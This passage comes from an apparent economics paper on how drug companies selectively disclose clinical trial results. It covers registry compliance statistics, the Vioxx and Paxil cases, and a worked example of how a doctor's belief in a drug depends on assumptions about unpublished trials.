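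Dai and colleagues give two well-known cases. Merck was slow to release data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. According to legal filings, GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. They note that outright falsification is less common and usually brings harsher penalties. This matches the assumption in section 4 that senders can hide results but not forge them.

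Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that 40.9 percent of the 4,209 trials with results due to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. They print the number of punctual trials as 722, but 40.9 percent of 4,209 is about 1,722, so they appear to have dropped a digit. About 2,490 trials missed the deadline, but their results were not necessarily being hidden, since some companies and universities may be slow with paperwork.

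Trial registration, one of the examples of commitment in section 1, shows only that a trial exists and how its investigators designed it. The signaling scheme also includes the company's rule for deciding what to publish, which the reader has to infer from what is missing.

An invented example shows how much depends on that inference. Suppose that 30 percent of new drugs work, and that a trial comes out positive for 80 percent of drugs that work and 5 percent of those that don't. A doctor reads about one positive trial.

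| What the doctor believes about the other trials | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|
| There are none | 0.87 |
| The company ran five and had room to show only one | 0.65 |
| The company ran twenty and had room to show only one | 0.40 |
| The registry lists five, and the company would have published any other success | 0.01 |
| The registry lists five, and the other four are late for reasons unrelated to their results | 0.87 |

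The last two rows describe the same registry and the same article. If companies always reported on time, the doctor could treat a gap in the record as a failed trial. When well over half of all results are late, a gap may mean very little. Weak compliance therefore delays individual results and also protects companies that are hiding something, because their silence looks like everyone else's. Silence was ambiguous in the same way in section 4, where the prosecutor sometimes had no test.

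A registry also helps only readers who consult it and count the trials. Farina and colleagues studied receivers who knew how many pieces of evidence the sender held, which is equivalent to having a perfect registry, and these receivers were still too optimistic. Their results also bear on disclosure rules. Requiring a sender to publish a fixed number of results does little if she has many more to choose from, because she already publishes that many and picks the best. Even when she has no extra results, forced disclosure has mixed effects in their simulations, because some honest senders use silence to signal bad news.

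We can't calculate a company's persuasion value from trial records. That value depends on the beliefs doctors start with, how sure they must be before they prescribe, and what each prescription is worth to the company, and a reporting rate measures none of these. We also can't use the rate to work out what the company would have earned if doctors had known its publication rule. The theory of unseen schemes is about the gap between those earnings and the company's actual earnings.

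The regulator who reviews registered trials knows far more about the scheme than a doctor who reads the journals, so a single drug can involve a nearly known scheme for one receiver and a hidden one for another. Companies also choose trial designs for reasons other than persuasion, such as cost, the number of available patients and what regulators will accept. A company might get the same sales from a cautious design with full disclosure as from a lax one with selective publication, and the record of which results were reported on time would not show how close either came to U*.
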